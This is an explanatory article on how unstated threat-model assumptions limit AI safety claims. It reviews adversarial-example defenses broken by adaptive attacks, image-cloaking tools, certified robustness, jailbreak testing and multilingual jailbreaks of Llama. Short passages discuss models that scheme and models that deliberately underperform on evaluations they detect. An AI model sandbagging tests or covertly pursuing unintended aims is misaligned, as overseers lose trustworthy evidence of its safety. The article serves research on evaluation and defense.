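# Unstated threat-model assumptions and the limits of AI safety claims

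## What is a threat model, and how does a safety claim depend on one?

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that the system, or a protection around it, keeps some harm below some level. Examples include "this model will not help anyone build a weapon" and "our filter stops attackers from hijacking the assistant". Developers make such claims when they release a model, researchers make them when they publish a defense, and regulators and customers act on them. Whether a claim is true depends on who might cause the harm and what they want, know and can do. Assumptions about these things make up the threat model, a term that AI researchers share with computer security. The claim's scope is the set of attackers, systems, settings and periods for which someone has supported it.

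Much of the careful thinking about threat models in machine learning came from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses against such inputs, calls the threat model "an integral component of the defense itself". The threat model specifies the conditions under which the defense should hold and exactly what it guarantees under those conditions, so a defense without one is incomplete.

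A threat model describes an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal might be to cause any error or one particular error. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless but may not mind if some harmless programs are flagged. Capabilities need limits, because an attacker who can do anything always wins. Someone who can rewrite the model's stored parameters doesn't need to craft clever inputs. In image research, the attacker usually starts with a natural image x and may change it to any image x′ whose distance from x is at most some small number ε. Under one common measure of distance, no pixel may change by more than ε. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the model and its defenses.

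The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by much the same properties. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, adds three more: the stage at which the attacker gets in (such as during training or after release), the parts of the system the attacker can reach, and whether the effect outlasts an update. These properties are harder to specify for language models. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of such models, argues that their problems are less clearly defined than the older ones because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure.

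### Why a claim needs a threat model before anyone can refute it

Carlini and colleagues argue that a safety claim needs a threat model because scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict them. Without a threat model, they argue, a defense is often either impossible or trivial to refute. Suppose a developer claims only that a classifier is "robust", and a critic finds an altered image that fools it. The developer can reply that no realistic attacker would make that alteration, and can say the same about any other example, so no experiment can refute the claim. Alternatively, the critic can take "robust" literally and refute the claim by painting over the whole image, which teaches nothing useful. Specifying the attacker in advance prevents both problems.

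Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe a system failing but can never observe that it is secure, because it may still fail later. Similarly, no number of years without an attack can refute an undated prediction that one will happen. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither proves the password safe nor refutes anyone who calls it unsafe. Stating a time period helps only partly, because a period without a successful attack doesn't show that no attack could have succeeded.

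*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop in response to counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought even theorems do. This works only if the claim is specific enough for a counterexample to refute it.

### What the attacker knows, and who moves first

A white-box attacker has full access to a model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tests defenses for language models, further divides black-box attackers into those who also see the model's numerical scores for each possible next piece of text and those who see only the finished output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, has white-box access to it. Carlini and colleagues note that a defense that withstands white-box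 attackers also withstands black-box ones, but a defense that withstands black-box attackers may still fail against white-box ones.

The principle that a defense should survive the attacker knowing its design is much older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He used "system" to mean the tables, code books and machines. The key could stay secret, as long as the correspondents could change it at will. He reasoned that if many officers carry the code book, any engagement may expose it.

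Kerckhoffs also rejected the view, held by some authorities, that a cipher need only resist the enemy for three or four hours because orders in war don't need secrecy for longer. He replied that a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it stays sensitive for much longer than a day. And once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key.

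Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The secret can be fresh random numbers for each input, but not a fixed random quantity added to every output, because an attacker can find that quantity by comparing an output with the expected one and then subtract it.

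An attacker who knows the defense can also be adaptive, changing the attack to defeat it. A static test instead uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defense. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat this as a question of who goes first. If the attacker commits first, the defender can study a fixed set of attacks and train a model to handle them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defense. Anyone who releases a product has moved first, although the operator of an online service can move again by updating it.

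Untargeted testing also misses failures that an attacker would look for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Wang and colleagues therefore do not count tests of a fixed attack on a fixed defense as evidence of robustness to someone who knows the defense or can keep trying. Such adaptive attacks broke many image-classifier defenses that had seemed sound.

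It is harder to decide how much effort to assume the attacker will make. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, and they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an imperfect malware detector may still be worth running if evading it takes enough resources. Herley adds a reason not to assume the worst by default. One attack can disprove the assumption that attackers cannot do something, but no observation can disprove the assumption that they can, so precautions accumulate and nobody has grounds to drop any. Developers should state in the safety claim how much attacker effort they assumed.

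### The conditions of a complete claim

With its conditions written out, a safety claim takes this form:

> For every attacker in set A, acting on system S in setting E during period T, harm H stays below level h.

A is the set of attackers, each described by their goals, knowledge, capabilities and budget. S is a particular version of a model together with its filters and instructions, and E is the place and manner of use. With S, E and T held fixed, r(a) is the rate at which attacker a brings about H. The claim is that the maximum of r(a) over A is below h. Enlarging A can raise that maximum or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. A claim about a set of attackers therefore implies the same claim about any subset, but evidence that the claim holds for a subset does not establish it for the whole set.

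The same reasoning applies to systems, settings and periods. When a safety claim omits a condition, readers naturally assume that it holds for any attacker, version or language, and indefinitely. If the claim doesn't name a harm, it covers every harm, and if it doesn't state a level of harm, it implies that there is none. Each omission makes the claim stronger than the tests behind it can support.

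The claim "Model X resists jailbreaks" leaves nearly all of the form blank. (A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.) The right-hand column below shows one invented way to fill it in.

| Condition | The bare sentence | A version somebody could test |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers (A) | Anyone, with any knowledge and budget | Holders of an ordinary account who know how the filters work and make up to 100 attempts per request |
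| System (S) | Every version and configuration of X | One dated version, with its filters switched on |
| Setting (E) | Any language, interface or connected tool | The public chat site, in English, without tools |
| Period (T) | Forever | The 90 days after release |
| Harm (H) | Any help that X should refuse | Weapon-making instructions that a panel of experts rates as usable |
| Level (h) | Zero | Success on fewer than 1% of requests |

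*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal threat model for jailbreaking that has similar requirements. It consists of a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests from which the test draws, and the conditions on the attacker. Details that look minor, such as the number of tries allowed, can matter a great deal. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker with 392 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

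The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods on one model. The comparison scored one method on the best of 392 responses per request and the other on a single response. It reported attack success rates (the share of requests on which the attack achieved its goal) of 89% and 31%, respectively. Chouldechova and colleagues also found a test list whose "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering that request is hardly a failure.

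The level h determines how much testing the claim needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if passing requires 299 independent prompts without one harmful answer, a model with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to 1/h, so a level of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts. Even then, the result covers only one prompting method and one scoring rule. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on the prompting method, the scoring, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model.

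### How assumptions go unstated

Evaluators sometimes make an assumption without noticing it. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave an open-weight Llama model 75 harmful requests from a standard English-language test set and got no unsafe answers. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375. The experiment was small, and software both translated the requests and scored the answers, so the rate for any single language is imprecise. The results still show that the absence of unsafe answers depended on the requests being in English.

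Gaikwad finds the same pattern in older fields. Academic cryptographers long tested the mathematics of their systems, but a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedure. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. The tests were valid for the conditions they covered. A fill-in form would not necessarily have prevented any of these problems, because someone has to think of listing language or skin color.

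In other cases a whole field takes the assumption for granted. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defending classifiers against small changes to an image and found that many never stated what they assumed about the attacker. They inferred the common assumptions from how well over fifty papers ran their tests. In these tests, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may alter it only slightly. They then looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep the altered image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Papers often cited an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead.

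Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model is a poor match for real threats. They defend it because it is precise enough for researchers to build on each other's work, and because a defense that fails under it will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer constraints. These are good reasons to use the model to find weak defenses, but they don't support a claim that a deployed product is secure.

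An assumption can also appear in the body of a document but not in its headline claim. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, whose top-level claim was that an "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" (had aims its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument covers only severe harm through scheming, in which a model covertly pursues such aims, and only in a particular deployment inside the company. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm.

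An author may also state the assumption too vaguely to test. In its safety framework, one developer promises a "compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, which it defines broadly as combinations of actors, attack pathways, bottlenecks in the model's abilities and types of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework 25% for the precision of its method because the developer does not explain how it will make that case or identify the bottlenecks. It is hard to say what finding would show that the developer had broken its promise.

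Wang and colleagues summarize each study in a template with fields for the operating assumptions and model version, what the method changes, the measure and test data, and the deepest consequence the study demonstrated. If a field is empty, they mark the claim incomplete rather than guess.

### False claims and claims read too widely

A claim is false if it fails within its own conditions, but a claim that holds there can still mislead people who apply it elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues apply this distinction to attackers as well as defenders. Suppose researchers claim that their defense withstands changes of total size up to 1.5 by one measure of distance, and a critic defeats it with changes that are small by a different measure. The critic's result is useful and may show that the defense has little practical value, but it doesn't disprove the claim, which didn't cover such changes.

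A developer whose safety claim is false has to fix the system or withdraw the claim, whereas a true claim that readers have interpreted too broadly needs its scope restated. Often the broad interpretation comes from the developer's own summary. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) calls it over-claiming to treat evidence from a bounded test as a guarantee about deployment without explicit assumptions linking the two, such as how closely the test environment matches the real one.

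The distinction can be abused. A developer who hasn't written down a claim's scope can answer every successful attack by saying the claim never covered it, which again makes the claim unfalsifiable. The developer therefore has to record the claim's conditions before the attack.

### Harm without an attacker

A claim of this form can also cover accidents, such as a stop sign blown over by the wind, which a self-driving car has to cope with too. For accidents, Wang and colleagues ask for a parallel description of operating conditions, without an invented attacker: the data used in training and testing, the disturbances and sensor errors to expect, the model version, and how severe the consequences could be. Set A is then a set of circumstances. Evidence that a system handles accidents does not show that it withstands attacks, because a system that tolerates random corruption of its inputs may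 still fail when someone chooses the corruption.

The source of harm may also be the model itself, as in DeepMind's safety case, and the questions about knowledge and capability then apply to it. The safety case treats a model's limited awareness of its own situation as a barrier to severe harm. The reviewers answered that a model without this awareness might receive the relevant information in its prompt, so the barrier depends on an unstated assumption that the setting won't supply that information.

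A model can also respond to testing differently from other hazards. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model recognizes a test and follows a single policy throughout, a thousand clean answers may all reflect that policy, and statistics that assume independent trials no longer apply.

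## Why did defenses against adversarial examples fail when attackers adapted?

Let c(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x, and let y be the correct label. An adversarial example for x is an image x′ such that

> D(x, x′) ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ y,

where D is the measure of distance and ε the small limit on the attacker's changes. Common choices for D are the number of pixels that differ (L0), ordinary straight-line distance (L2) and the largest change to any one pixel value (L∞). Under L∞, many papers set ε to 8/255. The attacker may then raise or lower every color value, on its scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

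Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2013, and many proposed defenses followed. A defense aims to raise robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. Gilmer and colleagues point out that computing this share exactly is NP-hard in general, so testers search for adversarial examples instead. The usual search starts at x and computes the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the image raises the classifier's error fastest. It takes a small step that way and repeats, sometimes thousands of times, while staying within the permitted region. Because a poor search can miss adversarial examples that exist, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and for many defenses the bound turned out to be very loose.

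### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector, the second has full access to it, and the third knows how it was built but has to train a substitute and hope that images that fool the substitute also fool the original.

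Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their makers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used stronger general-purpose attacks. Against an attacker with full access, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector was a classifier with an extra label for "adversarial". On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images made by an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the whole network, including the extra label, and it succeeded every time. The altered images were only about 10% farther from the originals than before.

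The 98.5% figure was correct, but it measured only how well a network can learn to detect the output of an attack that was not designed to evade it. Gilmer and colleagues think that such a detector may still have merit as a reactive defense, which its operator updates in response to the attacks currently in use. They suggest that this cycle of claim and refutation might not have happened if each paper had stated its threat model.

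### A search with nothing to follow

Researchers then began testing new defenses against gradient search with white-box access. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue. All nine argued for white-box robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left out two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They found that seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

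One example is thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually flips no digit, so the classifier's output stays exactly the same and the gradient is zero. When a digit does flip, the output jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. An ordinary gradient search therefore has no direction to follow and finds no adversarial example, and the tester counts the image as safe. But the encoding doesn't remove the mislabeled images within ε of x, and an attacker who estimates the direction some other way can still find them.

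The designers of thermometer encoding knew that ordinary search wouldn't work, so they wrote a special attack for their tests. They combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy at an ε of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient better and reduced the accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47% in their tests, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

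A defense can also make gradients useless by adding randomness, so that a direction computed for one random draw is misleading for the next. Another way is to pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The designers may not intend these effects.

Some results suggest that an evaluation's attack was too weak. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the white-box search must have missed some adversarial examples. In the thermometer paper's own results, a black-box attack cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An evaluation is also suspect if random guessing finds adversarial examples where the search found none, or if the classifier keeps some accuracy when the attacker can change the image without limit.

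The seven papers assumed that an attacker would search for adversarial examples only in the way the tester had. Their stated threat models covered anyone with white-box access who stayed within ε, but their evidence covered only attackers using one particular algorithm. One paper came close to stating this assumption. It proposed a defense that resized and padded each image at random, and it dismissed a stronger attack across the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues optimized over that whole range, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The seven papers' claims were false even under the threat models they stated.

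### Thirteen more defenses

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defenses against attacks designed for them. Hardly any of the defenses in the 2017 study had been tested this way in their original papers, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences to see whether the better tests had produced better defenses. Ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses, again within each paper's own threat model. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the other didn't reply.

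The table gives some of the results from 2018 and 2020. The image sets and values of ε differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy on re-evaluation | Weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (2018) | 32.8% | 0% | The attack allowed for only a few of the possible random choices |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model (2018) | 46% | 9% | The authors thought an attack on the whole system too hard to compute |
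| Silencing all but the strongest signals in each layer (2020) | 50% | 0.16% | Sudden jumps in the output hid the search direction |
| A vote among models with different tasks (2020) | 57% | 5% | There was no adaptive attack |
| A group of models trained to disagree (2020) | 48% | 0% | The search took too few steps, and they were too small |
| Averaging over random blends with other images (2020) | 57% | 43.9% | The attack didn't allow for the averaging |

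The group of models trained to disagree is perhaps the most sobering case, because most of its apparent robustness came from testers stopping their attacks too soon rather than from the defense itself. The original evaluation used several attacks, but they were all similar and stopped after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. Another attack, which did not exist when the defense was published, removed the remaining accuracy.

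Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses for variety, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of the field's failure rate. But they reported every defense they selected, and they don't say that the underlying ideas are all worthless. In the last row of the table, for instance, the score with the defense fell to about the 42.5% that the same model scored without it.

Tramèr and colleagues argue more generally that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. Withstanding a list of known attacks is therefore only a sanity check, even if those attacks were adaptive when they broke earlier defenses. Passing automated tests is also only a sanity check. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, did improve testing. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, reports that AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than fifty defended models and found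 that papers had commonly overstated their robustness. But AutoAttack had also been tried on four of the thirteen defenses, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the thirteen defenses, Carlini (2020) argues that capable researchers kept making the same mistake because the work is difficult, expert reviewers were scarce and incentives were poor. Each major conference was receiving between fifty and a hundred defense papers. Someone who has spent six months on a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with nothing to publish.

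Carlini's biggest concern was the scope of papers' claims. As far as he could tell, a defense paper could get accepted only by claiming that the defense worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Good papers with narrower claims kept getting rejected. This was his impression, not a count of reviews, but he had spent years finding flaws in defense papers. If he is right, reviewers were favoring the claims least likely to be true, and authors had a reason to leave out the conditions a defense depended on.

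### Do real attackers make small changes?

All of these re-evaluations accepted the small-change rule. Gilmer and colleagues, who questioned the rule itself, set out a range of rules that an attacker might face, from the tightest to the loosest:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody could notice | They found no compelling case |
| A given image with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
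| Anything that wouldn't arouse suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and the guards |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam that still advertises the product, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

People watching an illegal stream of a boxing match don't mind odd cropping or a thick border, so the pirate doesn't need to make the changes subtle. The mathematical distances between images are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but for most images it counts as a large change under any of the usual measures.

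To show how much depends on the rule, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defense then available for handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it within its stated limit, despite many attempts. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit plainly readable, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at random, with no knowledge of the model, caused an error within six tries half the time.

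An attacker can use even less effort by submitting ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses against small changes help this attacker because they make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper about how to weigh this loss of accuracy. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and developers should balance accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to small changes by estimating how often an attacker will be present.

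Research has since moved toward more realistic attackers, but perhaps not far enough. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) write that the criticism still partly holds and that papers remain vague about what the attacker knows.

### When the other side can wait

Cloaking tools show how much a defense can depend on whether the defender or the attacker moves first. These tools use adversarial examples to protect people's photographs. A person runs the tool on their photographs before posting them, and it makes small changes meant to mislead any model that later trains on them. *Fawkes* (2020) presented a cloaking tool against face recognition and reported 100% success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. The tool had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival tool, objected that the commercial tests had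 used a gallery of only 50 images.

A larger problem for both tools is that a posted picture can't be changed once someone has copied it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested the tools against an opponent who exploits this. They used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, cloaked one person's pictures at a time and averaged the results over 20 people. An ordinary model misidentified cloaked people 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. But because the tools were public, an opponent could run them on other people's photographs and train a model to recognize people despite the changes. That model made no more errors on cloaked people than on anyone else.

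An opponent who has never heard of cloaking can defeat it by waiting for better models. The first version of Fawkes had a substantial effect only on the model it was designed to fool. An update in April 2021 fooled its new target every time but did not fool a face recognition model released the month before. LowKey fooled that model but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP image model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces.

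Updating the tool didn't protect its earlier users. When half of a person's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new one, even the model that the update targeted misidentified the person only 6% of the time. A single uncloaked picture online could also undo much of the protection. The experiments used tidy, pre-aligned images, which may have made the faces easier to recognize. But they counted only the model's first guess, while police can look through a list of fifty, which gives them more chances to find the right person.

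Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call it an "unwritten assumption" that the cloaks would also work on future or adaptive models. The assumption put people at risk, since those who trusted the tool might post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline.

*Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that protects artists from image generators that copy their style. The developers did state their assumption, telling users on their website, on Twitter and by email that Glaze was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat it. Glaze had more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023.

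The warning about future attacks turned out to be too narrow. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. They trained one image generator on protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, then asked crowdworkers to compare the results. The workers would prefer the first generator's images 50% of the time if the protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly. When the researchers cleaned the protected pictures with off-the-shelf software before training, the median was above 40% for each of the three tools. The methods they used already existed when the tools came out.

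Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to get around it. With a different standard training script from the one its developers had used, the workers preferred 30% of the images made from protected art. Hönig and colleagues calculated that Glaze's own evaluation had implied at most 10%. A forger can use any script, so the original result depended on a condition the artist couldn't control.

The judges in this study were not artists. Hönig and colleagues approached artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' limits. Protection also varied a lot between artists, and no artist had a way to check how well they were protected.

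Glaze's developers responded with a version that resists these particular methods, but it can't protect pictures already in circulation. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) then presented a system that detects and removes such protections. The University of Cambridge reported that the system detected images protected by NightShade, another tool for artists, with 99.98% accuracy.

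### What held up

Supporters of the small-change game can reply that they never meant it to represent a real attacker. According to Gilmer and colleagues, an early paper by Goodfellow and co-authors intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems. *Position* describes resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, which makes the game a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues also value it as a measure of progress separate from accuracy, since classifiers that outperform people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing after small changes.

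As a minimum test, the game did its job. It exposed a long series of weak defenses, and it also identified one that worked. Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that solve

> min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over changes δ of size at most ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where L is the classifier's error. The inner maximum plays the attacker, who looks for the most damaging change to each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that result. Athalye and colleagues attacked a well-known version of this method and could not reduce what its authors had claimed for it. Those authors had named a distance and a limit, and had run the checks that expose obfuscated gradients. Their 47% on CIFAR-10 looked far less impressive than thermometer encoding's 80%, but it survived.

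Training on L∞-bounded changes held up against adapted attacks within those bounds, but it gives only limited protection when the attacker measures distance differently. A digit classifier trained this way scored zero once its backgrounds changed. Researchers had hoped that a solution to this toy problem would carry over to broader ones, but so far little has carried over.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

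Progress on the toy problem has been real but slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 defended classifiers that appeared up to 2024. The best on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at the standard limit of 8/255, so an attacker who stays within that limit can still beat it on about a quarter of images. The 98 models in that group average about 53%. On ImageNet, a larger collection of more varied photographs, 30 models average about 47% at half that limit.

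Bunzel's main complaint is that papers rarely report how much accuracy models lose in exchange for robustness. The best defended CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes roughly thirteen times as many mistakes on those images. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, defended models lose an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

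These robustness figures all come from AutoAttack. The leaderboard that supplies them is meant to exclude defenses that only hinder gradient search, but the figures are still upper bounds on robustness, and each applies to a single measure of distance. Models do much worse when the attacker can choose among attacks. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested sixteen models against nine types of attack at twenty strengths, and in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing.

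Withstanding small changes also doesn't seem to make a classifier categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined four ImageNet models trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, along with 17 other robust classifiers, and found that they did not. *Position* calls even the small-change problem "largely unsolved" and expects the problem to be harder for language models, whose attackers face no such clear limit.

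## What does a mathematical proof of robustness leave out?

Most of the defenses in the previous section failed against attacks that their designers hadn't tried. A robustness certificate avoids that problem because it is a proof, for one particular image, that a classifier gives the same label to every image within some distance of it, including images that no search has found. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas searching for adversarial examples gives an upper bound.

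### What a certificate guarantees

By 2019, exact methods of proof still worked only on moderate-sized networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a robustness guarantee for randomized smoothing, which works with a network of any size. To label an image, the method makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to each copy and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label.

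The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Suppose that the ordinary classifier gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives that label to every image within a straight-line (L2) distance of

> R = s × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If color values run from 0 to 1, s is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. To see why, imagine moving the image by a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the top label's share of the copies falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s). At a distance of 1 that share is still about 63%, a clear majority. At 1.16 it reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. For a sense of scale, a distance of 1 is enough to change a single pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by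 8 steps out of 255.

The certificate in this example guarantees that no change smaller than 1.16 will alter the smoothed classifier's label, whatever the attacker knows and however much computing power they have. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error.

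The certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct. It also does not cover larger changes, including some that are small by another measure. For example, shifting every color value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, the usual L∞ limit, moves it an L2 distance of about 1.74. The classifier may also give no answer, because in practice it estimates the vote from a sample and abstains if the result is close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker just inside the radius can make it abstain often.

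Certification also reduces accuracy. At a radius of 1, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier gave a correct and certified label to 37% of test images, and it labeled 57% of unaltered images correctly.

### The true label can change inside the radius

Certified accuracy counts the label of an altered image as correct if it matches the label of the original. This makes sense only if the alteration doesn't change what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for alterations that do change what the image shows. An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered image that people label differently from the original but the classifier labels the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5.

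One tested digit classifier had a proof of at least 87% accuracy against any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Within this limit, an attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which removes most of the contrast.

Software altered 100 digits within the limit, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people helped label the results. The classifier gave 96% of the software's images their original labels but agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the handmade images, about as often as random guessing would. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but it doesn't guarantee 87% accuracy because people no longer see the original digit in many of the altered images.

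Training for robustness seems to have made this problem worse. On the software-made images that had changed people's answers at the 0.4 limit, an undefended classifier agreed with the people 51% of the time, while five defended classifiers did so between 8% and 27% of the time. However, not all of those defenses claimed to withstand changes this large.

A smaller radius makes the assumption safer, but it is hard to define a distance measure that always places two images with the same label closer together than two with different labels. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new image by finding the nearest labeled example, so constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

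For photographs, the assumption is more plausible at the radii researchers can currently certify. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear in photographs too, once classifiers can withstand much larger changes.

### The attacker can leave the radius

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) attacked smoothed classifiers with image changes larger than the certified radius that still looked natural. The attacker had white-box access and tried to produce a wrong label with a certificate. On CIFAR-10, one version of the attack succeeded on every image that the classifier did not abstain from labeling, and a more restricted version succeeded on 98.5%.

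At a noise level of s = 0.5, the attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. Anyone who took a large radius to mean the label was trustworthy would have trusted the attacked images more. The result was weaker on ImageNet, where the attacked images averaged 0.38 and the natural ones 0.61 at the same noise level.

These certificates were all valid. A certificate applies to images close to the one the classifier receives, and the operator of a deployed system usually has no original to compare that image with. If an attacker has already changed the image a lot, the certificate shows only that a further small change won't alter the wrong label.

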